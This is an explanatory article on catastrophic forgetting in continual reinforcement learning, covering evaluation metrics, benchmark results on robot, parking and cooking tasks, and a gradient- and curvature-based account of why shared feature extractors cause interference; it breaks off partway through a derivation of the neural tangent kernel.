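# Catastrophic forgetting in continual reinforcement learning, and why shared feature extractors interfere across sequential tasks

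## What does it mean for a reinforcement-learning agent to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a neural network trains on something new. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, it occurs when one program has to learn several tasks in sequence. For example, a simulated robot arm learns to hammer in a nail, spends the next million steps learning to push a block to a target, and can then no longer hammer. Researchers in continual reinforcement learning study such sequences and try to build agents that keep old skills while learning new ones.

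Researchers observed catastrophic forgetting in neural networks before deep learning. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units after it, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one, and then the 17 that contain a two. According to French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five training trials on the twos. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first gradually, so the word "catastrophic" seemed to fit the network's sudden loss. Roger Ratcliff soon found the same thing in networks of other types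 and sizes. French traced the forgetting to the feature that makes such networks useful. Because one set of weights holds everything, what the network learns about one case carries over to others, but new learning can also damage what it learned before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes today's deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually. In reinforcement learning, the timeline in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with CHILD, an agent from the 1990s, and then jumps to 2016, when researchers began to train deep networks on one Atari game after another.

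### An agent that hammers and then pushes

Reinforcement learning splits the world into an agent and an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation of the environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. In Continual World, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks by Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), the observation is a list of twelve numbers: three for the position of the gripper, six for the positions of one or two objects, and three for the goal. The action is four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes it. Hammering and pushing each have their own reward formula, which guides training. For evaluation, the benchmark checks only whether the object ended up within a set distance of its goal.

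A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, to the return. The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A robot arm that already grips the hammer is normally in a state of higher value than one whose hammer is out of reach.

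Many agents keep two networks. The actor holds the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. Training pushes the actor towards actions to which the critic gives high values, so errors in the critic become errors in behaviour. The critic itself learns by a method called bootstrapping, in which the target for each estimate contains another of the critic's own estimates. In its simplest form, given by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the update is

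V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the size of the learning step. Suppose the critic values the current state at 0.50 and the next one at 0.70, and no reward arrives in between. The target is 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 0.50 to about 0.52. If the 0.70 was wrong, the new estimate inherits part of the mistake. When training stops, the critic has no further role: the actor alone moves the arm. An agent could therefore lose its whole estimate of how valuable hammering states are and still hammer well.

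Agents also differ in the data they learn from. An on-policy agent learns only from data its current policy has just collected, then discards it. An off-policy agent can also learn from data its older policies collected, which it stores in a replay buffer and samples in batches for training. The agents in Continual World are off-policy, but Wołczyk and colleagues empty the buffer whenever a new task begins, so neither network receives any hammering data once training on pushing starts.

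### Trunk and heads

The agent's network usually has two parts. The shared feature extractor, or trunk, includes every layer up to the second-to-last and turns the observation into features, a list of numbers that summarise the situation in a form useful for control. The last layer, the head, computes a weighted sum of these features. A value estimate, for instance, is V(s) = ⟨φ(s), w⟩, where φ(s) is the vector of features and w is the vector of the head's weights. An actor's head produces actions or action probabilities in the same way. Tasks can share one head, or each can have its own.

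In Continual World, all tasks share a trunk of four layers with 256 units each, and every task has a separate head. The actor's head for pushing outputs a mean and a spread for each of the four action numbers. The actor's trunk has about 200,000 weights, and each head has about 2,000. Separate heads therefore protect roughly one per cent of the weights that produce a task's behaviour, and training on the next task can change all the rest. The twelve numbers of the observation do not identify the current task, so something outside the network has to select the right head.

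Although the damage can happen in the trunk, sharing it keeps the agent small and may let one task reuse features learned for another. Twenty separate actors of this kind would need about 4 million weights, while one trunk with twenty heads needs about 240,000. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited resources could store all its data and train a separate model for each task, but they think this defeats the purpose of continual learning, which is to handle many tasks with limited resources. Hammering and pushing both require the arm to reach for an object and bring it to a goal, so features the trunk has learned for one may reduce the practice needed for the other. Separate networks would avoid the forgetting but could not share features this way.

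### Scoring a sequence of tasks

In the standard experiment, an agent trains on task 1 for a fixed number of steps, then on task 2, and so on through N tasks, while the experimenter regularly tests it on all of them. Plain sequential training, which many papers call fine-tuning, trains the same network on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. It is usually compared with multi-task training, in which the agent trains on all the tasks at once and always has fresh data from each.

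Write pᵢ(t) for the agent's success rate on task i after t training steps, Δ for the number of steps per task, and T = NΔ for the end of the sequence. Final average performance is the mean score over all tasks at the end:

P = (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(T)

Forgetting compares each task's score at the moment its training stopped with its score at the end. Wołczyk and colleagues define it as

F = (1/N) × Σ [pᵢ(iΔ) − pᵢ(T)]

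Backward transfer, in the form that Pan and colleagues give, measures the same change with the opposite sign and leaves out the last task:

BWT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ [pᵢ(T) − pᵢ(iΔ)], for i from 1 to N − 1

Suppose the arm learns to hammer, then to push, then to close a faucet, with these invented scores:

| Task | Score when learned | Score at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
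| Push | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Close faucet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Final average performance is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or 0.53. The losses add up to 1.0, so forgetting (F) is 1.0 / 3 = 0.33, and backward transfer (BWT) is −1.0 / 2 = −0.5. The signs differ because forgetting subtracts the late score from the early one, and backward transfer does the reverse. The sizes differ because forgetting also averages in the faucet task, which comes last and so always has a loss of zero. In general, BWT = −F × N/(N − 1) for N tasks. With two tasks, backward transfer is twice the size of forgetting, so an agent that goes from perfect hammering to none at all has a forgetting score of only 0.5. With twenty tasks, the two measures are nearly equal in size.

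Papers use different formulas, and some can mislead a reader who compares numbers across papers. Pan and colleagues average forgetting over N − 1 tasks and set a floor at zero for each task, so later improvement on one task cannot offset losses on others. If pushing in the example had risen from 0.8 to 0.9 while hammering still collapsed, the signed formula would give 0.2 and the floored one 0.35. Other papers measure the fall from the best score the agent ever reached. Wołczyk and colleagues put the floor under backward transfer instead, so that only gains count. Their results for plain sequential training therefore list a backward transfer of 0.00 beside a forgetting score of 0.73. The zero means that no old task improved; the signed formula would have given about −0.77.

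Forward transfer looks at the new task instead of the old ones. It measures whether earlier training speeds up or slows down learning, by comparing two learning curves: that of the agent that arrives from earlier tasks, and that of a fresh agent that learns the task alone. Let AUC be the area under the first curve, which is just the average success rate over the training period, and AUCᵇ the area under the second. Then

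FT = (AUC − AUCᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵇ)

If a fresh arm averages 0.40 while it learns to push and an arm that has already learned to hammer averages 0.55, forward transfer is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, so the earlier training produced a quarter of the possible improvement. The best score is 1, but the score can fall far below −1 on easy tasks, because a fresh agent that learns almost at once makes the denominator tiny. Results also depend heavily on the pair of tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues found that hammering first gave a forward transfer of 0.64 to closing a faucet and 0.03 to pushing.

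### Losses that are not forgetting

A low score on an old task does not by itself show that the agent forgot it, because the agent may never have learned it. An arm that reaches 0.1 on hammering and ends at 0.1 has a forgetting score of zero, which is better than that of an arm that falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the second arm ends up much better at hammering. In Continual World, an agent that kept all its old data and trained on everything together scored only 0.07 on forgetting, but its final average performance was 0.12, so it had little to forget. Final performance alone does not show forgetting either, since an average of 0.53 could come from an agent that learned three tasks moderately well and kept them all. Forgetting scores are meaningful only alongside the scores the agent reached when it first learned each task.

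Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting, but people easily confuse the two because both arise when a network trains for a long time on changing data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network to distinguish one pair of image classes after another. On early pairs it classified up to 88% of test images correctly, but by the 2,000th pair it did about as well as a linear model or worse. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not have directly caused the drop. In a second experiment, a simulated ant-like robot trained with a standard on-policy algorithm had to walk while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. It walked well until the first change, then progressively worse.

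Klein and colleagues define loss of plasticity by comparing two networks after the same training on the newest task. The first has already been trained on all the earlier tasks, and the second starts from random weights. Loss of plasticity is the first network's remaining error minus the second's, so a positive number means that experience has made the network a worse learner. The test for forgetting returns the agent to an earlier task, such as hammering, and checks whether the arm still hits the nail without further training. An agent can fail either test and pass the other. Forward transfer comes closer to measuring plasticity, but other effects also influence it. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on the same task twice in a row and found an average forward transfer of 0.38. When they kept the replay buffer between the two rounds and changed nothing else, it rose to 0.58, so part of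 what looked like poor learning was a lack of data.

Reducing either failure tends to worsen the other, a tradeoff researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) describes forgetting as a result of this dilemma, because weights that suited the old task shift to suit the new one when nothing constrains them. Freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting, but the arm would never learn to push.

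A success rate doesn't show how much an agent has forgotten. It measures only whether the hammer reached its target, so a slightly altered movement and a complete loss of the skill can both score zero. Early researchers ran into this problem too, and Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring "savings", the time a network needs to relearn the old material. French reports that networks that seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found cases where they could not. An agent whose score falls to zero can no longer perform the task without retraining, but its weights may still hold a good part of what it once learned.

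## How much do agents forget when tasks come in sequence?

An agent that learns from scratch, with nothing to protect its old skills, can usually do the last task at the end of a sequence but almost none of the earlier ones. Continual World measures this forgetting precisely, with narrow confidence intervals, because Wołczyk and colleagues ran the full sequence with 20 random seeds.

### Ten robot tasks, two rounds

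The simulated arm learns to hammer in a nail, push a puck around a wall, close a faucet, push a puck backwards, pull an object with a stick, press a handle from the side, push a puck to a target, place an object on a shelf, close a window and unplug a peg. It then repeats the sequence, for a total of twenty training periods. Each lasts 1 million steps, or 5,000 episodes of 200 steps. Objects start each episode in random positions, so the arm cannot succeed by memorising one movement.

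The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that rewards it for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. Each of the twenty periods has its own head, so the agent starts with a new head even when the hammering task repeats. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters test the agent ten times on every task.

Plain sequential training ended with an average success of 0.05 and a forgetting score of 0.73. Together these two numbers imply that the agent averaged about 0.78 on each task at the moment its training stopped, so it had learned most of the tasks well before it lost them. The 0.05 is what one perfect score and nineteen zeros would give. That is probably close to what happened, because the sequence ends with unplugging the peg, a task on which the arm had a success rate of at least 0.97 after the first round. Other sequences gave nearly the same result:

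| Sequence | Final average success | Forgetting | Average if only one task is solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, standard order | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 10 tasks, 20 random orders | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 10 tasks, two rounds | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 30 tasks, random orders | 0.04 | not given | 0.03 |

The order of the tasks and the length of the sequence therefore made little difference to how much the agent kept. The drop in score varied more between individual tasks, from 0.54 for placing an object on the shelf to 0.99 for pushing the puck backwards, both in the first round. But almost every final score was zero, so these differences mostly reflect how well the agent had learned each task.

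The second round also works as a rough test of whether anything survived. If the trunk still held part of the hammering skill, the arm should relearn hammering faster than a fresh agent learns it. It did not. Average forward transfer fell from 0.32 in the first round to 0.08 in the second, and nine of the ten tasks took longer to learn the second time, relative to a fresh agent. Hammering went from 0.13 to −0.30. (The 0.13 should have been about zero, since nothing came before the first task, which gives some idea of the noise.)

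Even so, the trunk may have kept some knowledge of the old tasks. The second round began with a new head, an empty replay buffer and 10,000 steps of random actions, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may also have lost some plasticity by then. Any of these could have hidden that knowledge.

### Four ways to park a car

The agents in Continual World never see old data again after switching tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that differ in what data they keep. Each agent has to park a simulated car in a marked space without crashing or running out of time. It trains for 500,000 steps on each of four tasks, which differ only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, diagonal at 25°, diagonal at 50°, and parallel.

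One agent uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that limits how far each update can change the policy, and another uses SAC. The third, Drama, first trains a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to each action, and then trains a PPO agent on experience simulated by the model. Each agent played 30 test episodes every 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs, or three for Drama.

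PPO had a backward transfer of −0.904. Since a success rate cannot exceed 1, its average success on the first three tasks was below 0.1 by the end. In the learning curves, performance on perpendicular parking dropped sharply for both PPO and Drama at the first task switch, while 25° parking improved. The world model did not help, even though the car moves in the same way in all four tasks. Nolle and colleagues suggest this is because the policy trained inside the model is still specific to one task at a time.

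SAC kept its perpendicular parking skill for longer, through the whole 25° task, and began to lose it only at around step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer, which holds 1 million samples, probably delayed the loss. While SAC learned 25° parking, the buffer still contained all the data from perpendicular parking, so the agent kept practising both. The buffer filled up at step 1 million, and each new sample then replaced the oldest one. Half of the perpendicular data was gone by step 1.25 million, and all of it by 1.5 million. The timing fits this explanation, but the 50° task also began at step 1 million, and the study did not test other buffer sizes.

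The forgetting came from the order in which the data arrived, not from a network too small for four skills. The experimenters trained the same agents for 2 million steps and picked one of the four tasks at random for each new episode, so each task still got about 500,000 steps. All three agents reached success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task, so the network had room for all four skills.

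This control is limited because none of the agents learned parallel parking well, even when it was the only task. PPO levelled off at around 60% after 1 million steps. The experimenters had designed the reward for perpendicular parking, and it treated a well-parked car in a parallel space as far from its goal if the car faced the wrong way. The control therefore shows room for three good skills and one mediocre one.

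Reversing the order instead impaired learning on later tasks. Agents that began with parallel parking had lower success on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than agents that learned those tasks alone. In an earlier version of the experiment that used only PPO, Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025) found in *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* that an agent starting with parallel parking learned none of the four tasks, so it had little to forget.

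### Games, kitchens and pretrained robots

Before these robot benchmarks, researchers mostly used Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) trained agents on sequences of these games when they introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Schwarz and colleagues (2018) also trained agents on Atari sequences. Unlike Continual World, the games supply images as input. But Wołczyk and colleagues point out that a sequence of ten games typically takes 100 million steps or more, and that the games have too little in common for studying transfer. Denker and Gepperth (2026) add in *CRoSS* that each game is hard in itself, which makes it difficult to separate the difficulty of the game from the difficulty of learning in sequence.

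They also find Continual World inadequate because its observations give the exact positions of objects, so standard robotics formulas could steer the arm without learning. Their own benchmark includes a small wheeled robot that uses a camera to follow coloured lines or decide which objects to push, with 150 variants of each problem.

Losses in newer benchmarks are about as severe when agents learn from scratch. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) uses the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents share a kitchen and must fetch onions, cook soup and deliver it. Each task is a new kitchen layout, on which the agents train for 100 million steps. A score of 1 means they delivered as many soups as the best possible lone cook could. With plain sequential training, the agents finished at 0.05 on the easiest kitchens and 0.01 on the hardest, while agents with the best protection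 against forgetting scored above 1 on both.

The forgetting score on the easiest kitchens was 0.70, close to Continual World's 0.73, but the two numbers measure different things. Continual World compares performance at two moments, while Tomilin and colleagues average the share of the original score that has been lost over the whole period since the task ended, giving more weight to the time just after the switch. An agent that loses a skill slowly will therefore do better on their measure than one that loses it at once, even if both end at zero.

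In another experiment, the kitchen stayed the same while the agent worked with eight partners in turn. Without protection against forgetting, its ability to cooperate with each partner dropped sharply once the next arrived. An agent with a single shared head did as well as or better than one with a separate head for each partner. Agents in Continual World also had a separate head for each task and still forgot nearly everything.

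Large pretrained models are the main exception. A vision-language-action model produces robot movements from camera images and a written instruction, and has usually learned from many robot demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind on sequences of simulated manipulation tasks, using an on-policy method and no access to earlier tasks. Its forgetting on three sets of tasks was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points; the negative figure means that old tasks improved. Final average success on the first set was 81%, against 86% for multi-task training. Forgetting stayed below 2 points when they varied the camera position, the lighting or the order of tasks, and the model kept most of its skill over a sequence of 30 tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant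 to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance.

This result is hard to compare with the others. The model already succeeded about 57% of the time before reinforcement learning began, whereas the arm's policy in Continual World was trained from scratch. Hu and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small matrices added to them. They count this as plain sequential training, but freezing the weights already limits how far the model can change. That limit is fairly loose, though, because the trainable part still had around 100 million parameters, some 500 times as many as the whole actor trunk in Continual World.

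Removing LoRA and training all the weights reduced final success to 7% and raised forgetting to 41 points. With reinforcement learning and LoRA but a network of 12 million parameters, pretrained to a similar level, final success was 13%. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on recorded actions raised forgetting to 79 points. So the pretrained model did not always resist forgetting, and its size, LoRA and reinforcement learning all seem to have been necessary.

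The small network's forgetting score was only 11 points, even though its success rate had fallen from about 67% to 13%. The score measures the drop from the success rate the network reached when it finished training on a task, so it leaves out any ability the network gained in pretraining and lost before it began training on that task.

### What the curves leave out

Most of these scores come from widely spaced tests, which can miss changes in between. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) tested agents more often, using two simple problems in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and observes four numbers. Each new task applied a different fixed rotation or reflection to these numbers and added a label identifying the task, while the physics and reward stayed the same. Plain sequential training still led to catastrophic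 forgetting.

They then had the agent keep practising all the earlier tasks when a new one began, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. Every training batch contained equal amounts of data from each task. They tested the agent every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task. With all four algorithms they tried, performance on earlier tasks fell sharply after at least one of the switches and then recovered partly or completely. Tests every 10,000 or 20,000 steps, as in the parking and robot-arm studies, could miss such a short dip, and a score taken only at the end of each task would miss most of it. A test just after a switch could make a temporary drop look like a permanent loss.

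For two of the algorithms, both versions of SAC, the experimenters also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the weights before and after the new task. On average, these networks did about as well on the first task as the networks at the two ends. So there was a path from the old weights to the new ones that kept the old skill, but training did not follow it.

A skill that scores zero may be gone or merely unused, and even frequent tests would not show which. Training on pushing may have destroyed the features that hammering needs, or the trunk may still compute them in a changed form that the old hammering head, whose weights have stayed the same, can no longer use. To tell these cases apart, one could freeze the trunk and train a new hammering head on it, or measure how quickly the whole network relearns the task. Relearning time is also ambiguous, as the second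 round of Continual World showed, because an agent that relearns slowly may have forgotten the task or become worse at learning anything. Tomilin and colleagues had agents repeat a sequence of ten kitchens and found that they learned worse on later passes, while the share of inactive units in the network rose from 41% to 51% over ten passes.

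## Why does training a shared feature extractor on a new task damage an old one?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights to reduce its error on the current batch of data, without limiting how the change affects its outputs on other data. While the simulated arm trains on pushing, each update shifts the shared trunk's weights in the direction that reduces the pushing loss fastest. Hammering uses the same trunk, so the arm's hammering movements change too. A short calculation shows how much damage a single step does and why only some pairs of tasks harm each other.

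### One step on the new task

Let w be the list of all the shared weights. Each task has a loss, a number that training tries to reduce: L_A(w) for the old task A and L_B(w) for the new task B. In reinforcement learning the loss of a policy is in effect minus its expected return, which agents estimate from batches of experience. The gradient g_B holds the slope of B's loss with respect to each weight, and a training step of size η replaces w with w − ηg_B. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and its bend there, gives the effect on A:

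change in L_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + (η²/2) g_Bᵀ H_A g_B

The dot product g_A · g_B is positive when the two tasks would move the weights in roughly the same direction, so that training on B also improves A, and negative when they would move them in opposite directions, so that A gets worse. H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss, and g_Bᵀ H_A g_B measures how sharply that loss curves upwards along B's step. The loss may be flat in some directions, so the weights can move a long way along them without affecting A.

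When A is fully learned, its loss is at a minimum and its gradient is zero. The dot product with B's gradient is therefore also zero, and only the curvature term remains. Since a loss cannot curve downwards at a minimum, a small step on B can at best leave A's loss unchanged. *PLATE* (2026), which proposes a continual learning method, relies on the same observation that in a well-trained model, curvature dominates the forgetting caused by small updates. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that, as long as the approximation holds and each task ends at a minimum, an algorithm avoids forgetting only if it moves the weights along directions that are flat for the tasks combined.

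A half-learned task still has a gradient, and for small steps the gradient term outweighs the curvature term, because η² shrinks faster than η. Reinforcement learning often leaves tasks in this state, as it did with parallel parking. The gradient term can also lower the old task's loss, if the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning on ten algorithmic tasks in sequence and compared the gradients of every pair of tasks. The gradients pointed in similar directions on average, and the model forgot only modestly. Its score on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs rose while it trained on later tasks. These results fit the formula, though some individual pairs may still conflict.

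### The same step in a network with two weights

Suppose a shared trunk with two weights, w, turns an input x into a single feature w · x. Each task k has its own head a_k and outputs a_k × (w · x). The trunk starts at w = (1, 0), and both heads equal 1. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, so its output is already correct. Task B has the input (1, 1) and the target 3, but its output is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and we train only the trunk, on task B alone.

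B's error is −2, so its gradient is −2 × (1, 1) = (−2, −2). A step of size 0.1 moves the weights to (1.2, 0.2). A's output rises from 1 to 1.2, although nobody touched A's head, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.02. The formula gives the same number. A's gradient is zero, its curvature matrix has a 1 for the first weight and zeros everywhere else, and (0.1²/2) × (−2)² = 0.02. Further steps continue in the same direction:

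| Training on B | w | Output for B | Output for A | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One step | (1.2, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Two steps | (1.36, 0.36) | 1.72 | 1.36 | 0.065 |
| Convergence | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

Because task A is fully learned, its gradient starts at zero, and curvature alone causes the damage in the first step. That step moves A off its minimum, so by the second step A has a gradient again. This gradient points against B's, and the conflict causes much of the later damage. The second step adds 0.045 to A's loss, 0.032 from the gradient term and 0.013 from curvature.

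When A is fully learned, the first step on B raises A's loss by the same amount whether B's target is a given distance above or below B's output. If the target were −1, the weights would move to (0.8, −0.2), A's output would fall to 0.8, and its loss would again be 0.02. When A is only half-learned, the direction matters. Suppose w = (0.5, 0), so that A's output is 0.5 and should be 1. One step towards a target of 3 for B raises A's output to 0.75, closer to its own target, while one step towards a target of −3 lowers it to 0.15.

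If B's input is (0, 1) instead, training moves w from (1, 0) to (1, 3), and A's output stays at 1. The weights move more than twice as far as before, but only in a direction that A's input doesn't use. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a general form of this result for networks that are nearly linear in their weights: forgetting equals the squared size of the product of the old task's features and the change in the weights. In the example, that product is (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1 for the harmful B and (1, 0) · (0, 3) = 0 for the harmless one. Whether B damages A therefore depends on whether their inputs to the shared weights overlap. In a deep network, those inputs are the features that the layer below produces.

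The damage was also avoidable, because setting B's own head to 3 and leaving the trunk alone would have solved B without affecting A. Gradient descent instead spreads the correction over every weight that can reduce the error. If the trunk and B's head train together in very small steps, A's output ends at about 1.47, so a separate head roughly halves the damage in this case but doesn't prevent it.

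### Does curvature predict forgetting in larger networks?

Most of the evidence comes from supervised learning. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) used the expansion above to argue that a network forgets less when training on the first task ends in a wide minimum, where curvature is low. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) tested this idea on language models that learned one task after another. The models forgot significantly less of the tasks that had ended in wide minima, and a regression on this relationship had an R² of 0.85.

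Forgetting depends on the new task's gradient as well as the curvature around the old solution, since both appear in the formula. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first solution fixed and found that forgetting still varied a lot with the choice of second task. The largest slope in the new task's first gradient correlated strongly with how much the network later forgot. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) measured the old task's curvature in the direction of the new task's gradient, which is nearly the formula's curvature term. This measure depends on task order, so learning B after A may cross a flat region of A's loss, while learning A after B climbs a steep region of B's.

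The expansion is reliable only near the starting weights, and plain sequential training can move the weights far from them. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound on forgetting becomes uninformative when the weights move arbitrarily far. It still found a clear correlation between curvature and forgetting in networks of this kind, so the relationship seems to hold even where the derivation does not.

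In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared gradient-trained reinforcement-learning agents with evolution strategies (ES), a method that scores many randomly altered copies of a network and moves the weights towards the better ones. Because ES improves the average score of the altered copies, it should favour solutions that survive small changes. They tested this by adding random changes to each layer of a policy and recording the size at which half of the altered policies could no longer do the task. ES policies tolerated the largest changes, while PPO policies tolerated only very small ones. They also counted how many altered policies could do both the current task and the next one. That share correlated with a method's combined score, which is the return it reaches on each task minus what it later forgets. ES scored significantly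 better than every reinforcement-learning method in 8 of 18 settings, and no reinforcement-learning method beat all the evolutionary methods in any setting.

The result agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation, and the methods differ in much more than the width of their solutions. Random changes also test the average effect over many directions, while the curvature term concerns only the direction in which training on the next task moves the weights.

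### Why the damage must pass through the trunk

In the two-weight network, A's head never changed. The same holds for the agents in Continual World, so we can infer where their forgetting comes from. This inference is based on how Wołczyk and colleagues set up training, and they do not report it as a result.

While the arm learns to push, it trains only on pushing data. The loss on this data depends on the trunk and the pushing head but not on the hammering head, so the hammering head's gradient is exactly zero. The Adam optimiser that trains the network keeps running averages of past gradients, so it can continue to move a weight for some time after its gradient has vanished, but the experimenters reset those averages at every task switch. The hammering head's weights should therefore be exactly the same at the end of the sequence as they were at the end of training on hammering.

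The collapse on earlier tasks must have come through the shared layers of the actor's trunk, because almost nothing else could change how the arm hammers. Only the actor moves the arm, and the simulated hammer, nail and test have not changed.

The skill may still survive in the trunk. In the small network, the output for A is 2 instead of 1 after training on B, and setting A's head to 0.5 would correct it.

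### Overlap is also what makes learning transfer

A table with one entry for every possible observation would never suffer from interference, because changing one entry leaves the rest alone. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use this comparison to explain the dilemma. A table does not scale to large numbers of observations, and what it learns about one observation does not carry over to similar ones. A robot arm with such a table would have to learn to hammer separately for every position of the nail. Likewise, in the two-weight example, a step on B moved A's output closer to its target when A was half learned, but only because their inputs overlapped. If B's input had been (0, 1), training on B would have neither harmed nor helped A.

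Shared features cause both transfer and interference, so one might try to share them between similar situations but not dissimilar ones. One old proposal is to use sparse features, where only a few are active (non-zero) for any observation. Similar observations would still activate many of the same features. Dissimilar observations would have hardly any active features in common, so an update for one would barely change the weights used for the other.

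Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton tested this on a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns from a replay buffer, uses a single network to estimate the value of each action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They added various penalties that might encourage sparse features and measured overlap as the number of units active for both of two observations, divided by the number of units that are ever active. The division matters because many units were dead, meaning inactive for every observation, and without it a network with few live units would have low overlap by default.

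In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A penalty on the squared activations of the last hidden layer reduced overlap from 0.64 to 0.22. The reward was −1 for each step except the one on which the car reached the top, so one can work out from the total how often it got there in 200,000 steps. These are averages over 500 runs:

| Samples in the buffer | Arrivals, plain DQN | Arrivals, DQN with activation penalty |
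|---|---|---|
| 100 | 143 | 531 |
| 1,000 | 973 | 1,334 |
| 5,000 | 1,115 | 1,401 |
| 20,000 | 1,063 | 1,424 |
| 80,000 | 696 | 1,437 |

A small buffer contains only the most recent experience, so the network cannot rehearse the rest. The agent with sparser features performed better with small buffers, although it also lost most of its performance with only 100 samples. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton take poor results at either extreme as a sign of interference, but the gap at 80,000 samples is harder to interpret because a very large buffer also fills the batches with outdated behaviour.

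Low overlap did not reliably bring good performance. In the same task, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights left overlap at 0.45 and did as well as the activation penalty, with 1,406 arrivals at a buffer size of 5,000. In a second task, catching falling objects, the penalty that produced the lowest overlap (0.15) left only 38 of 256 units alive and earned less than plain DQN (10,666 against 11,658). Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton conclude that sparse features help if enough units stay alive, but they did not test this separately.

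### Why sparse features are not enough

Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They start from the change in the network's output f at one input x after a step on another input x′. For small steps it is

change in f(x) ≈ −η × (slope of the loss at x′) × K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) is the dot product of the output's gradients at the two inputs, known as the neural tangent kernel. In the two-weight example K is 1 × 1 × (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, the slope is −2, and A's output changes by 0.2, as before. This also ties overlap to curvature. For a squared error that has reached zero, the curvature term is exactly half the square of this change in output: 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

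In reinforcement learning, other quantities replace the error, but the kernel remains. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) derives the unintended changes in an agent's critic and actor networks. The critic's changes depend on the kernel and the gap between the value estimate and its bootstrapped target. The actor's changes depend on the kernel and the slope of the value with respect to the action.

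To keep what it knows about x, a network needs K(x, x′) close to zero whenever x and x′ are dissimilar. If the trunk is fixed and only the head learns, K is simply the dot product of the two feature vectors, and sparse features are sufficient. But if the trunk learns too, K has another part. For a network with one hidden layer, where unit i has output σᵢ, slope σ′ᵢ and head weight uᵢ,

K(x, x′) = Σ σᵢ(x) σᵢ(x′) + (x · x′ + 1) × Σ uᵢ² σ′ᵢ(x) σ′ᵢ(x′)

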